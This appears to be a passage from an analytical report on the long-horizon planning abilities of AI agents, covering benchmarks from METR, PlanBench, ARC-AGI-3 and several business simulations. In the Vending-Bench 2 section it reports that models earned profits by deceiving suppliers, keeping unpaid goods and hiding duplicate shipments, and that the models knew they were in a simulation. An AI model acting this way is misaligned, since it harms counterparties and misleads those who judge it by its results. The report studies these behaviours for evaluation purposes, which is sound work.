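These figures are only illustrative, because two points always fit such a curve perfectly and the 80% column lies far below the task lengths used to fit it. But they suggest how Naam and the people he criticises can both be right. The 50% horizon more than doubled in seven months, while the 80% horizon hardly moved. Agents began to finish many long tasks they used to fail, but still failed a fair number of short ones. Someone who can discard a bad result and try again will care about the 50% horizon, while a crew whose oxygen depends on the result will care about the 80% horizon.

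AI agents did even worse on freelance work, though this result is older. In October 2025, the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI published the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay in fields such as architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours. Human judges compared each agent's work with the freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it. Manus, the best agent when the index was published, passed on 2.5% of projects, and GPT-5 passed on 1.7%.

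Every agent in that first round is now more than a year old, so the scores cannot support line 1 as a claim about present systems. They do show that task length explains little of how well an agent performs. METR's original curve for GPT-5 predicts success on about a fifth of software tasks that take 11.5 hours. That is more than ten times GPT-5's success rate on freelance projects that typically take as long. Most of the shortfall must have come from the kind of work, such as drawings and video that a client would pay for, and from judges who looked at the whole result.

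### Why longer tasks fail more often

A long task gives an agent more chances to go wrong. If it gets each step right 99.9% of the time, and one mistake ruins the task, it will finish 1,000 steps with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. It will finish 10,000 steps about once in 22,000 attempts.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, has used this arithmetic against language models since at least 2023. A model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, an answer of n tokens stays on course with probability (1−e)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. LeCun concluded that the problem is inherent in the design and that only a different kind of model can fix it.

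The formula is correct, but it assumes that the error rate is the same at every token and that the model never recovers from an error. The second assumption is doubtful, because an agent that writes a bug in line 40 of a program can run the program, read the error message and fix the line.

The philosopher Toby Ord tried a similar idea on METR's data in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). In his model, an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of the task, measured in human working time, much as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. The 50% horizon is then a half-life:

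probability of success = 0.5^(t/h)

An agent with a half-life of one hour would finish half of all one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of four-hour tasks. Under this model, the 80% horizon is always 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about one-seventieth of it.

GPT-5's results don't fit a constant failure rate. With a 50% horizon of 137 minutes, its 80% horizon should have been about 44 minutes, but METR found 25. The fit is worse for Claude Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's first estimates as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, while a constant failure rate predicts 93 minutes at 80%.

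OpenAI's data differ from the model in the same way. If the failure rate is constant, doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. The success rate should therefore have fallen from 46% on tasks of two to four hours to about 21% on tasks of four to eight hours, but OpenAI measured 35%. The same calculation gives 5% for March, when the measured rate was 13%.

Assuming a constant failure rate therefore overestimates success on short tasks and underestimates it on long ones. One likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. If a model nearly always completes some kinds of task and never completes others, its average success falls slowly with length, and GPT-5's pattern of thirds looks much like that. Another possible reason is that agents notice and repair some of their mistakes. Success rates alone cannot distinguish between these explanations, which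 have different remedies on a long project. Keeping the agent away from the kinds of task it cannot do would help if the cause is a mixture of tasks. If agents repair their mistakes, better checking should let them work for longer.

### Longer runs from more reliable steps

Compounding also means that small gains in the accuracy of each step can greatly lengthen the tasks an agent can finish, as *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha et al., 2025) points out. If p is the accuracy of each step, an agent reaches a 50% chance of failure after ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps. That is 69 steps at 99% accuracy, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% would barely show on a test of single questions, yet it makes the longest feasible task ten times longer.

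One experiment tested how well models could carry out a plan they didn't have to make. Each model had a list of words paired with numbers, and each turn's prompt told it which words to look up. The model had to add their numbers to a running total, which was easy to do once and required no outside knowledge or planning. Larger models kept the total correct for many more turns than smaller ones, even when the smaller models had been perfect on the first turn.

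Accuracy per step also fell as the run went on, which the simple formula does not account for. To test whether earlier mistakes caused later ones, the researchers put more wrong totals into the record of earlier turns, and the model made more new mistakes. Larger models showed the same effect. Models trained to reason before answering largely avoided it, and GPT-5 with reasoning could carry out more than 1,000 steps in a single turn.

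These results suggest two ways to help an agent finish longer tasks. The agent can reason through each step before acting, and the harness can keep old mistakes out of the agent's context window.

### A million steps without a mistake

Meyerson and colleagues took both measures to an extreme in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 (2²⁰ − 1) moves. A model with 99% accuracy per move would have less than a 1 in 10⁴⁵⁰⁰ chance of completing them all unaided without an error.

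Their system never asks a model to remember the whole run. For each move:

1. The harness starts a fresh request that contains the strategy, the present position of the discs and the previous move, but none of the earlier history.
2. The model returns its next move and the position that results.
3. The harness discards any answer that is far too long or in the wrong format, because such answers are more often wrong.
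4. It keeps asking until one answer is k votes ahead of every other.
5. It accepts the winner and passes the new position to the next request.

If each vote is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes go to the same rival answer, which is the worst case, the right answer wins with probability:

1 / (1 + ((1−p)/p)ᵏ)

With p at 99%, (1−p)/p is 1/99. With a margin of three votes, about one move in 970,000 (99³) is wrong. The full puzzle has slightly more moves than that, so a run averages about 1.08 errors and has a 34% chance of having none. With a margin of four, about one move in 96 million is wrong, so the average drops to 0.011 errors per run and the chance of a perfect run rises to about 99%.

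Raising the margin from three votes to four takes only about a third more computing. At this accuracy most contests end without a single wrong vote, so a decision takes about 4.1 votes on average instead of 3.1. With the larger margin, a run that would probably fail will almost certainly succeed. In the actual experiment, a margin of three was enough because the model, the small and inexpensive GPT-4.1 mini, was more than 99% accurate on single moves. It completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

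The result refutes the idea that language models must fail at long tasks because their errors compound. LeCun's formula still describes a model that writes without interruption, but a harness that settles each step before starting the next keeps errors from carrying over. The system needed little generality and no autonomy, since the model chose only the next move.

The method did need a task whose steps a program can separate. In the Towers of Hanoi, the position of the discs captures everything that matters about earlier moves, so each new request needs no other history. In a software project, the reason for a decision made on Monday may affect a choice on Friday, so someone has to decide which parts of the history to pass on. If a summary leaves out a fact that matters, every vote will be based on the same incomplete history, and voting can't be relied on to correct the error.

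Voting also requires answers that a program can compare. A program can easily check whether two answers move disc 3 to the same peg, but two proposals for a settlement's water system could differ in a hundred details and both be good, or share a hidden flaw. Even when answers can be compared, voting helps only if the model gives the right answer more often than any single wrong one and its mistakes are largely independent. If it misunderstands a question the same way every time, the wrong answer will win the vote.

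Finally, Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy instead of having the model find one. A settlement could use the same method to reconcile a century of stock records or to check each day's valve settings against a written procedure. But it could not use the method to decide where to build, because that choice does not break into small steps whose answers can be compared, and the settlement may not be able to check the choice reliably for decades.

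## Test whether a model can make a valid plan

In the million-move Towers of Hanoi run, people supplied the strategy and the model carried it out. In a planning test, the model has to produce the plan itself. It gets a problem and returns a complete list of actions, and a program checks the list without anyone carrying it out. This separates bad planning from other reasons long jobs fail. For example, *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) describes agents that lose track of an earlier decision or declare a half-finished job done, which can happen even when the plan is good.

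### A three-block problem

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) is a widely used set of planning tests. Its problems use the simple kind of planning that Bylander proved hard in general, where a state is a list of facts that are each true or false. Each problem has a start state, a goal, and a set of actions. Each action has preconditions (facts that must be true before the action) and effects (facts that the action makes true or false).

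The checking program works through the plan one action at a time. It rejects the plan if an action's preconditions do not hold when the program reaches it, or if the final state does not meet the goal. Researchers usually write the problems in a formal language called PDDL, so they can give the same problem to a language model and to an ordinary planning program.

The best-known problems come from Blocksworld, where a hand moves blocks one at a time. To lift a block, the hand must be empty and the block must be clear, meaning that nothing is on top of it. The hand can stack a block only on another clear block. Suppose block C sits on block A, with block B beside them on the table, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C.

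| Action | Preconditions to check | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unstack C from A | C is on A and clear; hand is empty | A and B on the table; hand holds C |
| 2. Put down C | Hand holds C | A, B and C all on the table |
| 3. Pick up B | B is on the table and clear; hand is empty | A and C on the table; hand holds B |
| 4. Stack B on C | Hand holds B; C is clear | B on C; A on the table |
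| 5. Pick up A | A is on the table and clear; hand is empty | B on C; hand holds A |
| 6. Stack A on B | Hand holds A; B is clear | A on B, B on C |

Every precondition holds and the last state meets the goal, so the plan is valid. It is also as short as possible, because all three blocks have to move and each move takes two actions.

The problem is harder than it looks because completing either half of the goal first blocks the other. The planner is allowed to stack B on C straight away, but this leaves A at the bottom of a tower of three. If it instead clears A and stacks it on B, it can't move B onto C without taking A off again. Either way, the planner has to undo its own work. This is the kind of backing out that Jeremy Howard said language models did badly in 2023.

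### What happened when researchers renamed the blocks

Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University, which built PlanBench, tested new models for years on the same 600 problems with three to five blocks. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reports that by September 2024 the best ordinary language model solved 62.6% of them. The group also tested the models on a disguised version, which kept the rules but replaced the names of the actions and facts with misleading words. A program that simply follows rules would score the same on both versions, but no ordinary language model reached 5% on the disguised one.

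*Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) found a similar drop in GPT-4.1, from 92% to 18%. Such results supported the view in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) that the models were much better at finding patterns than at simulating what each action would do.

OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, did much better than earlier models in September 2024. It solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones, but only 37.3% when random strings replaced the names. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) found that on a delivery puzzle called Logistics, it solved 94% of problems with ordinary names and 52% with disguised ones. It was still weak on larger problems, solving 24% of the 110 Blocksworld problems that needed at least 20 actions.

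Classical planners, which search for a plan directly from the formal rules without having learned from text, can solve these problems much more cheaply. One of them, Fast Downward, solved all 600 problems in every version, taking about a quarter of a second for each on a personal computer. o1-preview took about 40 seconds for each ordinary problem and cost $42 per hundred problems.

### Reasoning models catch up with classical planners

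The finding that language models cannot plan is now out of date for problems with known rules. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) compares language models with classical planners on 360 problems written for the paper, in eight domains from an international planning competition. A later revision added models from 2026. Each language model had one attempt at each problem and no tools, while each classical planner had 30 minutes. The table shows how many problems each solved.

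| Planner | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA (classical, a common baseline) | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical, a 2023 competition winner) | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

With one attempt per problem, Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead of 11 over Scorpion Maidu is best treated as a tie. Results also varied widely by domain. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of 45 problems about making sandwiches for children with allergies, against 23 for Scorpion Maidu, but it solved only 16 problems about coordinating planetary rovers, against 34 for LAMA. A space agency should therefore test a model on problems like its own instead of relying on the total.

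Familiarity with the domains explains some of the success with random names. Gemini's reasoning showed that it often recognised four of the eight domains from their structure. But on the four it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer problems in total with random names than with ordinary ones. Valid plans could also be very long, such as GPT-5's 1,729-step plan for running an elevator.

Producing the shortest plan is harder than producing a valid one. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on Blocksworld problems with up to 220 goal blocks. About 58% of its answers were valid and 21% were as short as possible. Each tower in these problems held only one goal block, so the model could clear the towers one by one. With two goal blocks in each tower, it found valid plans about as often, but only 10%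 were optimal, and its valid plans were typically 25–35% longer than necessary. These results are more modest than the paper's description of the model as tracking the theoretical optimum almost perfectly. The model did outperform an optimal planner, but that planner had only 60 seconds per problem.

Researchers have disputed whether reasoning models have a hard limit. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, reported that the models' accuracy fell to zero once puzzles such as the Towers of Hanoi became complex enough. Alex Lawsen replied that writing out every move of the larger puzzles could exceed the models' output limits, and that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. When he asked instead for a short program that would print the moves, models did well on a Towers of Hanoi puzzle that they had supposedly failed. The original paper did find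 that models of the time were unreliable at writing out long solutions, but it did not show that they lacked a method. GPT-5's elevator plan is longer than the 1,023 moves needed to solve the Towers of Hanoi with ten discs.

### Goals that no plan can reach

A planner should also be able to report that a goal is impossible. If a settlement cannot feed 500 people with the greenhouses on the next ship, the founders need to know before launch. o1-preview identified only 27 of 100 impossible Blocksworld problems as impossible, and it wrote a full plan for 54 of them.

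*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in four older models that do not reason at length. The models recognised that a task was impossible in 32 of 360 attempts (9%), but wrongly called a solvable task impossible only once in 1,440 attempts.

Checking a single action and judging which states are reachable may be separate abilities. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested open models of up to 27 billion parameters on 1,040 questions. Larger models, and models that reasoned first, were better at judging whether an action was allowed and what it would change, but they improved much less at judging which states could ever be reached. Leading models are much larger than these, so they may not show the same gap. Adding a few impossible goals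 to any planning test would be an easy way to check.

### Trips, shopping and the whole plan

*DeepPlanning*, published by Zhang, Jiang and colleagues at Alibaba in January 2026, includes budgets and closing times, which Blocksworld lacks. It has 120 travel tasks and 120 shopping tasks. In the travel tasks, the model searches databases of trains, flights, hotels and sights, then writes a timetable to the minute with an itemised budget. In the shopping tasks, it has to fill a cart with the right products while taking account of sizes, delivery times, coupons and a budget.

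The hardest requirements are global constraints, which apply to the plan as a whole. For example, a long lunch can make the museum visit too late, and choosing more expensive shoes can lower the total price by qualifying the cart for a coupon.

The best model, GPT-5.2 on a high reasoning setting, got everything right on 35% of trips and 54% of shopping tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 23% and 45%. Reasoning helped a lot with trips; without it, Opus 4.5 got only 7% right.

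Most of GPT-5.2's failed trip plans were probably nearly right. On average, a plan passed 88.5% of the eight groups of common-sense checks, and 83.3% of plans met all the traveller's requests. If failures were independent, about 31% of plans would meet every requirement (0.885⁸ × 0.833), close to the actual 35%. A plan with many requirements therefore often fails even when each one is usually met, much as small errors add up over a long task.

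Zhang and colleagues also classified the errors in 140 failed runs by Claude Opus 4.5, many of which had more than one. The most common error was failing to make the whole plan fit together, which occurred 101 times in the 80 travel runs and 52 times in the 60 shopping runs. Another 86 errors in the travel runs broke constraints that the user had not mentioned, such as booking four people on a flight with two seats left. Scores also fell as trips grew from two days to seven. The models are about a year old, so their scores are a poor guide to current systems, but a settlement plan would have far more shared limits than a week's holiday.

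### Let the model propose and a program check

Kambhampati's group proposed a remedy for unreliable plans, called LLM-Modulo. It pairs a language model with one or more verifiers:

1. The model proposes a plan.
2. Each verifier checks it against the rules it covers, such as the preconditions of every action or the budget.
3. If a verifier finds a fault, the system returns the plan to the model with a description of the fault.
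4. The model revises the plan, and the loop repeats until every verifier accepts it or the allowed attempts run out.

If the verifiers are correct, the system never returns an invalid plan, however often the model makes mistakes. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati report that this design had solved 82% of a set of Blocksworld problems and 70% of Logistics problems before o1 existed. In the remaining cases the system found no valid plan, which is safer than returning an invalid one.

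As with voting, repeated attempts help most when the model's mistakes are independent. In that case, a model that is right 35% of the time would have about a 99% chance of producing at least one valid plan in ten attempts.

The verifier must also have information that the model lacks. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues used a second call to the same model as a critic, with the same history and no tools. The critic did not raise the success rate of any of the four models, and it made many runs hit their call limit.

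The main limit of LLM-Modulo is that someone must supply a correct verifier. A program can easily check that a plan stays within 20 tonnes of cargo. But if dust halves the harvest and the program's rules still assume that each greenhouse feeds ten people, it will approve a plan that leaves half the settlers without food. A classical planner has the same limit, because its guarantee covers only the rules that people wrote down.

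When the rules are known, these tests count against lines 1 and 3 of the argument. Making a valid plan does not require autonomy, because Gemini and GPT-5 did it by answering a single request, as an assistant does. It does not require generality either, since LAMA can only plan. Distance in time is not an obstacle in itself, because a basic planner or checker treats a step that takes ten years the same as one that takes ten seconds.

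More freedom to act can make the result worse. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues compared models that wrote a whole plan in advance with agents that acted one step at a time and whose run ended at the first disallowed action. GPT-4o solved 78% of the solvable tasks with its best planning method and 40% as an agent. The task was no harder for the agent, since it could have written the whole plan first and then followed it. Across all four models, the agents checked the current state before only 7% of their actions, though newer agents may be more careful.

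### When nobody supplies the rules

A classical planner cannot start until someone has described the actions and the goal. In ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, the agent receives neither instructions nor a stated goal (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). It has to try actions, work out how the environment responds, infer the goal, and then achieve it.

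*Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that people solved every task in a small 2025 preview set, while frontier models scored 0%. Frontier models still scored below 1% at the full launch. Scores then rose very quickly, but they depend on the harness. The Foundation's standard setup aims to treat every company's model alike, while the adapted setup uses features of OpenAI's own software.

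| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Frontier models at launch | under 1% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | |

The July scores come from The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI ran July's adapted test itself. For September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the standard score, and Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026) gives both the standard and adapted scores. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports GPT-6.2 Astra's adapted score. The two standard scores for November come from the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) and *Fable 5.2 is the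 New Bazooka* (2026).

The setups differ mainly in how much of the model's earlier reasoning they keep. In July, the standard harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action. OpenAI's version kept the reasoning and summarised older material instead of cutting it off, which raised the score almost fivefold. By September, the standard harness let a model carry forward notes it selected, but GPT-6 Astra still did much better when its full reasoning was kept.

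The harness, which Constantin's headline credits for Astra's 99.9%, explains only part of that score. GPT-5.6 Sol also had its reasoning preserved but scored 38.3%, so the newer model must have contributed a great deal. A model intended for a long project is therefore best tested together with the memory system it will use.

ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える* reports that Astra, in the adapted setup, solved 96% of levels in fewer actions than the median person who completed them. It also reports ARC Prize's caution that a near-perfect score on a limited set of closed environments does not prove that a system is AGI.

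ARC-AGI-3 gives some support to the claim that long-term planning requires general AI, because a planner with fixed rules cannot solve a problem whose rules it has to discover. But a fairly simple program can sometimes discover them. *Graph-Based Exploration* found that, on the 2025 preview tasks, a program that systematically recorded the states it had visited did much better than the leading language models of the time. ARC-AGI-3 gives less support to the claim that planning requires autonomy. The agent acts without approval, but the games would also allow a person to approve each move.

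The games also respond immediately to every action, so an agent can learn from a wrong guess within a few moves. Settlers testing their soil with trial plots may wait decades for results and, unlike the agent, cannot start over if they run out of food first.

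## Test whether an agent can run an enterprise through a simulated year

Several research groups now test agents by having them run a simulated business for six months or more of simulated time. The score is usually the money the agent has at the end. The agent has to guess what customers want and pay for stock before anyone buys it. A bad decision may come to light months later, when there is less money left to fix it. In Blocksworld, by contrast, the planner knows every rule, and in ARC-AGI-3 it sees the effect of each move immediately.

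These tests bear more directly on line 1 of the argument than METR's tasks do, because an agent's early choices limit its later ones. But most runs of the best-known test took only five to ten hours, so the results are weak evidence of how an agent would perform over a real year.

### One day in Vending-Bench

Backlund and Petersson (2025), in *Vending-Bench*, gave each agent $500 and a vending machine with 12 slots. The two founded Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in business. A simulated day runs like this:

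1. In the morning the agent receives a list of what customers bought, along with any new email.
2. It checks its money and its storeroom, and can search the web for products that sell well.
3. To order stock, it emails a wholesaler. A language model writes the wholesaler's reply, using facts about the real company. The goods arrive a few days later, and an email announces them.
4. It tells a second agent, which stands in for a worker on site, to fill the machine, set prices and collect the cash.
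5. Each action uses up between five minutes and five hours. When the agent has nothing left to do, it skips to the next day.
6. The program works out the day's sales from the prices, the variety on offer, the weekday, the season and the weather, adds some randomness, and charges a $2 fee.

No single step of the task is difficult. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218 in cash and stock over five runs, and o3-mini averaged $907. A person who had never seen the task worked at it for five hours and ended with $844, and the other seven models all averaged less than that. In its best run, Sonnet tracked its stock carefully and identified a rise in weekend sales that the person had missed, but it sold nothing in its worst run.

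### How the early agents failed

Most failures began when the agent read a delivery date in a supplier's email and, on the morning of that date, told a second agent to fill the machine. The goods came later in the day, so the second agent reported an error. A person would have checked again in the afternoon. In its shortest run, Sonnet declared the business closed and reported the $2 daily fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. Claude 3.5 Haiku sent its supplier legal threats every day and shortened the deadline from 30 days to one second.

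The agents misread the present state of the business and did not check it, and avoiding these failures did not require looking far ahead. Backlund and Petersson argue that full context windows did not cause the failures either, because the day an agent's window filled up was a poor predictor of the day its sales stopped. They also found that GPT-4o mini did worse with larger context windows.

The second finding is the stronger evidence. In seven of the nine models, sales stopped on average after the context window had filled, which could also happen if agents were losing facts they needed. Taking notes did not guarantee that an agent would use those facts later, since Sonnet wrote itself a long summary every day and never reread any of them.

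### Vending-Bench 2 and dishonest profits

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* lasts a full simulated year and scores the agent only on its bank balance. Its simulated world is also less reliable than the earlier version's. According to Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the scores, suppliers try to exploit the agent, deliveries fail, and customers demand refunds. Suppliers can also go out of business. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* describes a run in which GPT-5.1 paid a supplier that had already gone out of business.

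| Model | Average balance after a year |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | just under $5,500 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | just over $8,000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 |

Astra's margin of about $1,000 either way is too small for any of its runs to have collapsed as Sonnet's did in 2025. Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy could earn about $63,000, four times what Astra earned. It calculated that figure, and no person has shown in a trial that it is achievable.

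The models made some of their money by cheating. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 gave suppliers false price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 made a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. An earlier post, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), describes a model that behaved better than its predecessors and earned less. A buyer who chooses the model with the highest bank balance may therefore be choosing a more dishonest one. According to Inc. Russia, the researchers acknowledged that the models knew they were in a simulation, which makes it harder to predict how they would treat a real supplier.

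### YC-Bench and the clients who cheat

In Vending-Bench, a bad price shows up in the next day's sales. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) is designed to make mistakes take longer to detect. The agent runs a start-up for a simulated year with $200,000 and eight employees. It accepts contracts from six clients, assigns staff to them, and pays wages every month.

About a third of the clients cheat by increasing the work to at least three times the advertised amount after the agent accepts a job. The agent then almost always misses the deadline and pays a penalty of 35% of the fee. These clients offer good money and look like the rest, so the agent can identify them only from its own record of failed jobs. The harness keeps only the last 20 turns of the conversation, so the agent has to use its notes to keep track of anything older.

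The effects of early choices compound, whether good or bad. Finishing jobs for one client builds trust, which can halve the work on that client's later jobs. Each finished job also raises the wages of everyone who worked on it, so an agent that takes poorly paid work becomes less profitable over time. The successful models had pulled ahead within about 60 days.

He and colleagues ran 12 models three times each. Only three consistently ended above $200,000: Claude Opus 4.6, which averaged $1.27 million; GLM-5, which averaged $1.21 million; and GPT-5.4, which averaged just over $1 million. Seven of the 12 lost money on average. All 12 models date from early 2026 or before, and several have successors.

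Cheating clients accounted for 47% of the bankruptcies. In two-thirds of the runs, the agent's notes never named a client to avoid. Other agents kept good notes but ignored them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a correct formula for whether a job could meet its deadline and a rule to take one job at a time, then accepted four jobs on the next turn without inspecting any. Grok 4.20 noted that it had enough money for one more month, then took a job from a client for whom it had never completed a job.

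He et al. call note-taking the strongest predictor of success, but note-taking may partly reflect a model's general ability. Sonnet 4.6 wrote notes more often than GLM-5 and still lost about half its money on average.

### CEO-Bench and investments that pay back late

*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) simulates a subscription software company for 500 days. The agent starts with $1 million and no customers. It sets prices, buys advertising, pays for research and server capacity, negotiates with large customers, and reads complaints on a simulated social network. It does this by writing Python programs that call 34 tools and search a company database.

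The simulator contains 26 groups of customers. Each customer has a minimum quality they will accept at each price, and cancels if no plan meets it. The agent cannot see these minimums or how satisfied customers are, so it has to infer both from sales, cancellations and complaints. Competitors keep raising the quality that customers expect, and copy part of any general improvement the agent makes.

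The timing of payments makes this harder than running a vending machine. The agent pays its costs immediately, but customers pay monthly, research projects finish after an unpredictable delay, and a drop in quality later leads to cancellations and a worse reputation. In Claude Fable 5's best run, cash fell to about $626,000 by day 30 before growing to $12.6 million. An agent that judged its strategy by its bank balance would have abandoned that plan in the first month. In Vending-Bench 2, by contrast, the same model's balance grew fairly steadily once it found suppliers and products that worked.

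| Model | Cash after best run | Bankruptcies in three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million | 1 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $365,000 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $75,000 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $71,000 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | $33,000 | 2 |

Nine other models did no better than Opus 4.7, and four of them went bankrupt in every run. In all, 25 of the 48 runs ended in bankruptcy. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models than any of these.

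Some of the losses seem to come from a lack of foresight. In its memos, Opus 4.7 repeatedly chose to cut spending and wait, which protected its cash but left it with nothing to grow from. Chen and colleagues also had each agent forecast its cash four weeks ahead. In the first month, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 made much smaller errors than three models that later went bankrupt in every run. This is the most direct measurement of foresight in any of these tests, but it covers only five models, and the better forecasters were probably better at most other things too.

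Chen and colleagues shortened the simulation to 50 days, and no model finished with more than it started with. They conclude that the models are weak even at short-term goals. But if a winning strategy still has a large loss on day 30, then 50 days may be too short for anyone to make a profit.

The harness made a large difference. Chen and colleagues wrote a simple one that clears the agent's history every simulated week, except for its instructions and a file of notes. When they ran Fable 5 in Anthropic's coding harness, Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's, Codex, both models took far fewer turns per simulated day and earned less than with the simple harness. Chen and colleagues suspect that the products' built-in instructions, which suit software work, caused this.

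### Simple programs that beat the models

If a short program with fixed rules can run the business better than a language model, the job does not need generality. Chen and colleagues wrote such a program for CEO-Bench, and it made $15.8 million, more than any model did. The program never changes prices, spends targeted development and advertising money on a single group of customers, and adjusts server capacity to recent use.

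However, the comparison favours the program. Chen and colleagues tried 24 versions of it in the same simulated world and reported the best. The program also looks up the best advertising channel in the simulator's own table, which the agents cannot see. Its result shows that a simple strategy can do well, but not that anyone could have found that strategy without inside knowledge. The comparison in YC-Bench favours the agents instead, because the baseline always takes the best-paid job and assigns all the staff to it, so it does not adjust to avoid a cheating client.

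*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers a fairer contest. Each agent stocks 20 vending machines from one warehouse for 180 days, starting with 40,000 yuan. Orders take three days to arrive, a visit to a machine costs 35 yuan, and old stock expires. The competing program combines a stock-control formula from the 1950s with the last 30 days of sales, and uses only information that the agents can also see.

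| Manager | Average final assets |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309,000 yuan |
| Rule-based program | 211,000 yuan |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148,000 yuan |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134,000 yuan |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103,000 yuan |
| Kimi K3 | 92,000 yuan |

GPT-6.1 Sol beat the program in all three of its runs, and no other model beat it in any run. The program's results count against line 3 for routine supply work, because a program that can do nothing else outperformed four general models. But the best general model earned nearly 50% more than the program. The program also needed a person to recognise the job as a stock-control problem and choose the formula. Shi and colleagues mention a related test, RetailBench, in which an agent runs a supermarket with ageing stock, late deliveries and limited cash.

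### Separating poor foresight from poor records

The agents in AutoVend made some expensive mistakes that had little to do with looking ahead. In one run, Kimi K3 ordered 80 more units of a product when it already had 2,158 in the warehouse and had recorded no sales of it for a month. GLM-5.3-Flash made four requests to send out more units than it had, corrected itself, and made the same four requests five days later. In 13 of the 15 runs, daily growth was slower near the end than near the beginning, although the agents had far more data by then.

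An evaluator can often find the cause of a mistake by restarting the run just before it and supplying what the agent seems to have lacked:

| Mistake | Likely cause | What to change in the rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Closing the business over a late delivery | Misread the present state | Show the agent its current stock and undelivered orders |
| Returning to a client who cheats | Kept no record | Add a list of failed jobs by client |
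| Breaking its own rule on the next turn | Did not attend to its notes | Have a program block actions that break the rule |
| Reordering stock that does not sell | Did not consult the sales record | Put recent sales beside each order |
| Cutting investment before it pays back | Lacked foresight | Ask for a forecast of each option before the agent chooses |

Only the last of these mistakes requires looking months ahead to avoid. Better software around the model might prevent the other four, so they are poor evidence that assistants are inherently limited to near-term problems.

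### Real shops and a real café

Andon Labs has also put agents in charge of real businesses. In Project Vend, a collaboration with Anthropic that became public in June 2025, Claude ran a small shop. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) said that none of the company's agents had made a meaningful profit, even though its staff regularly stepped in. The agents handled small tasks well but had trouble with long-term planning and put pleasing customers ahead of profit. One sold credits that amounted to borrowing money from its customers on terrible terms.

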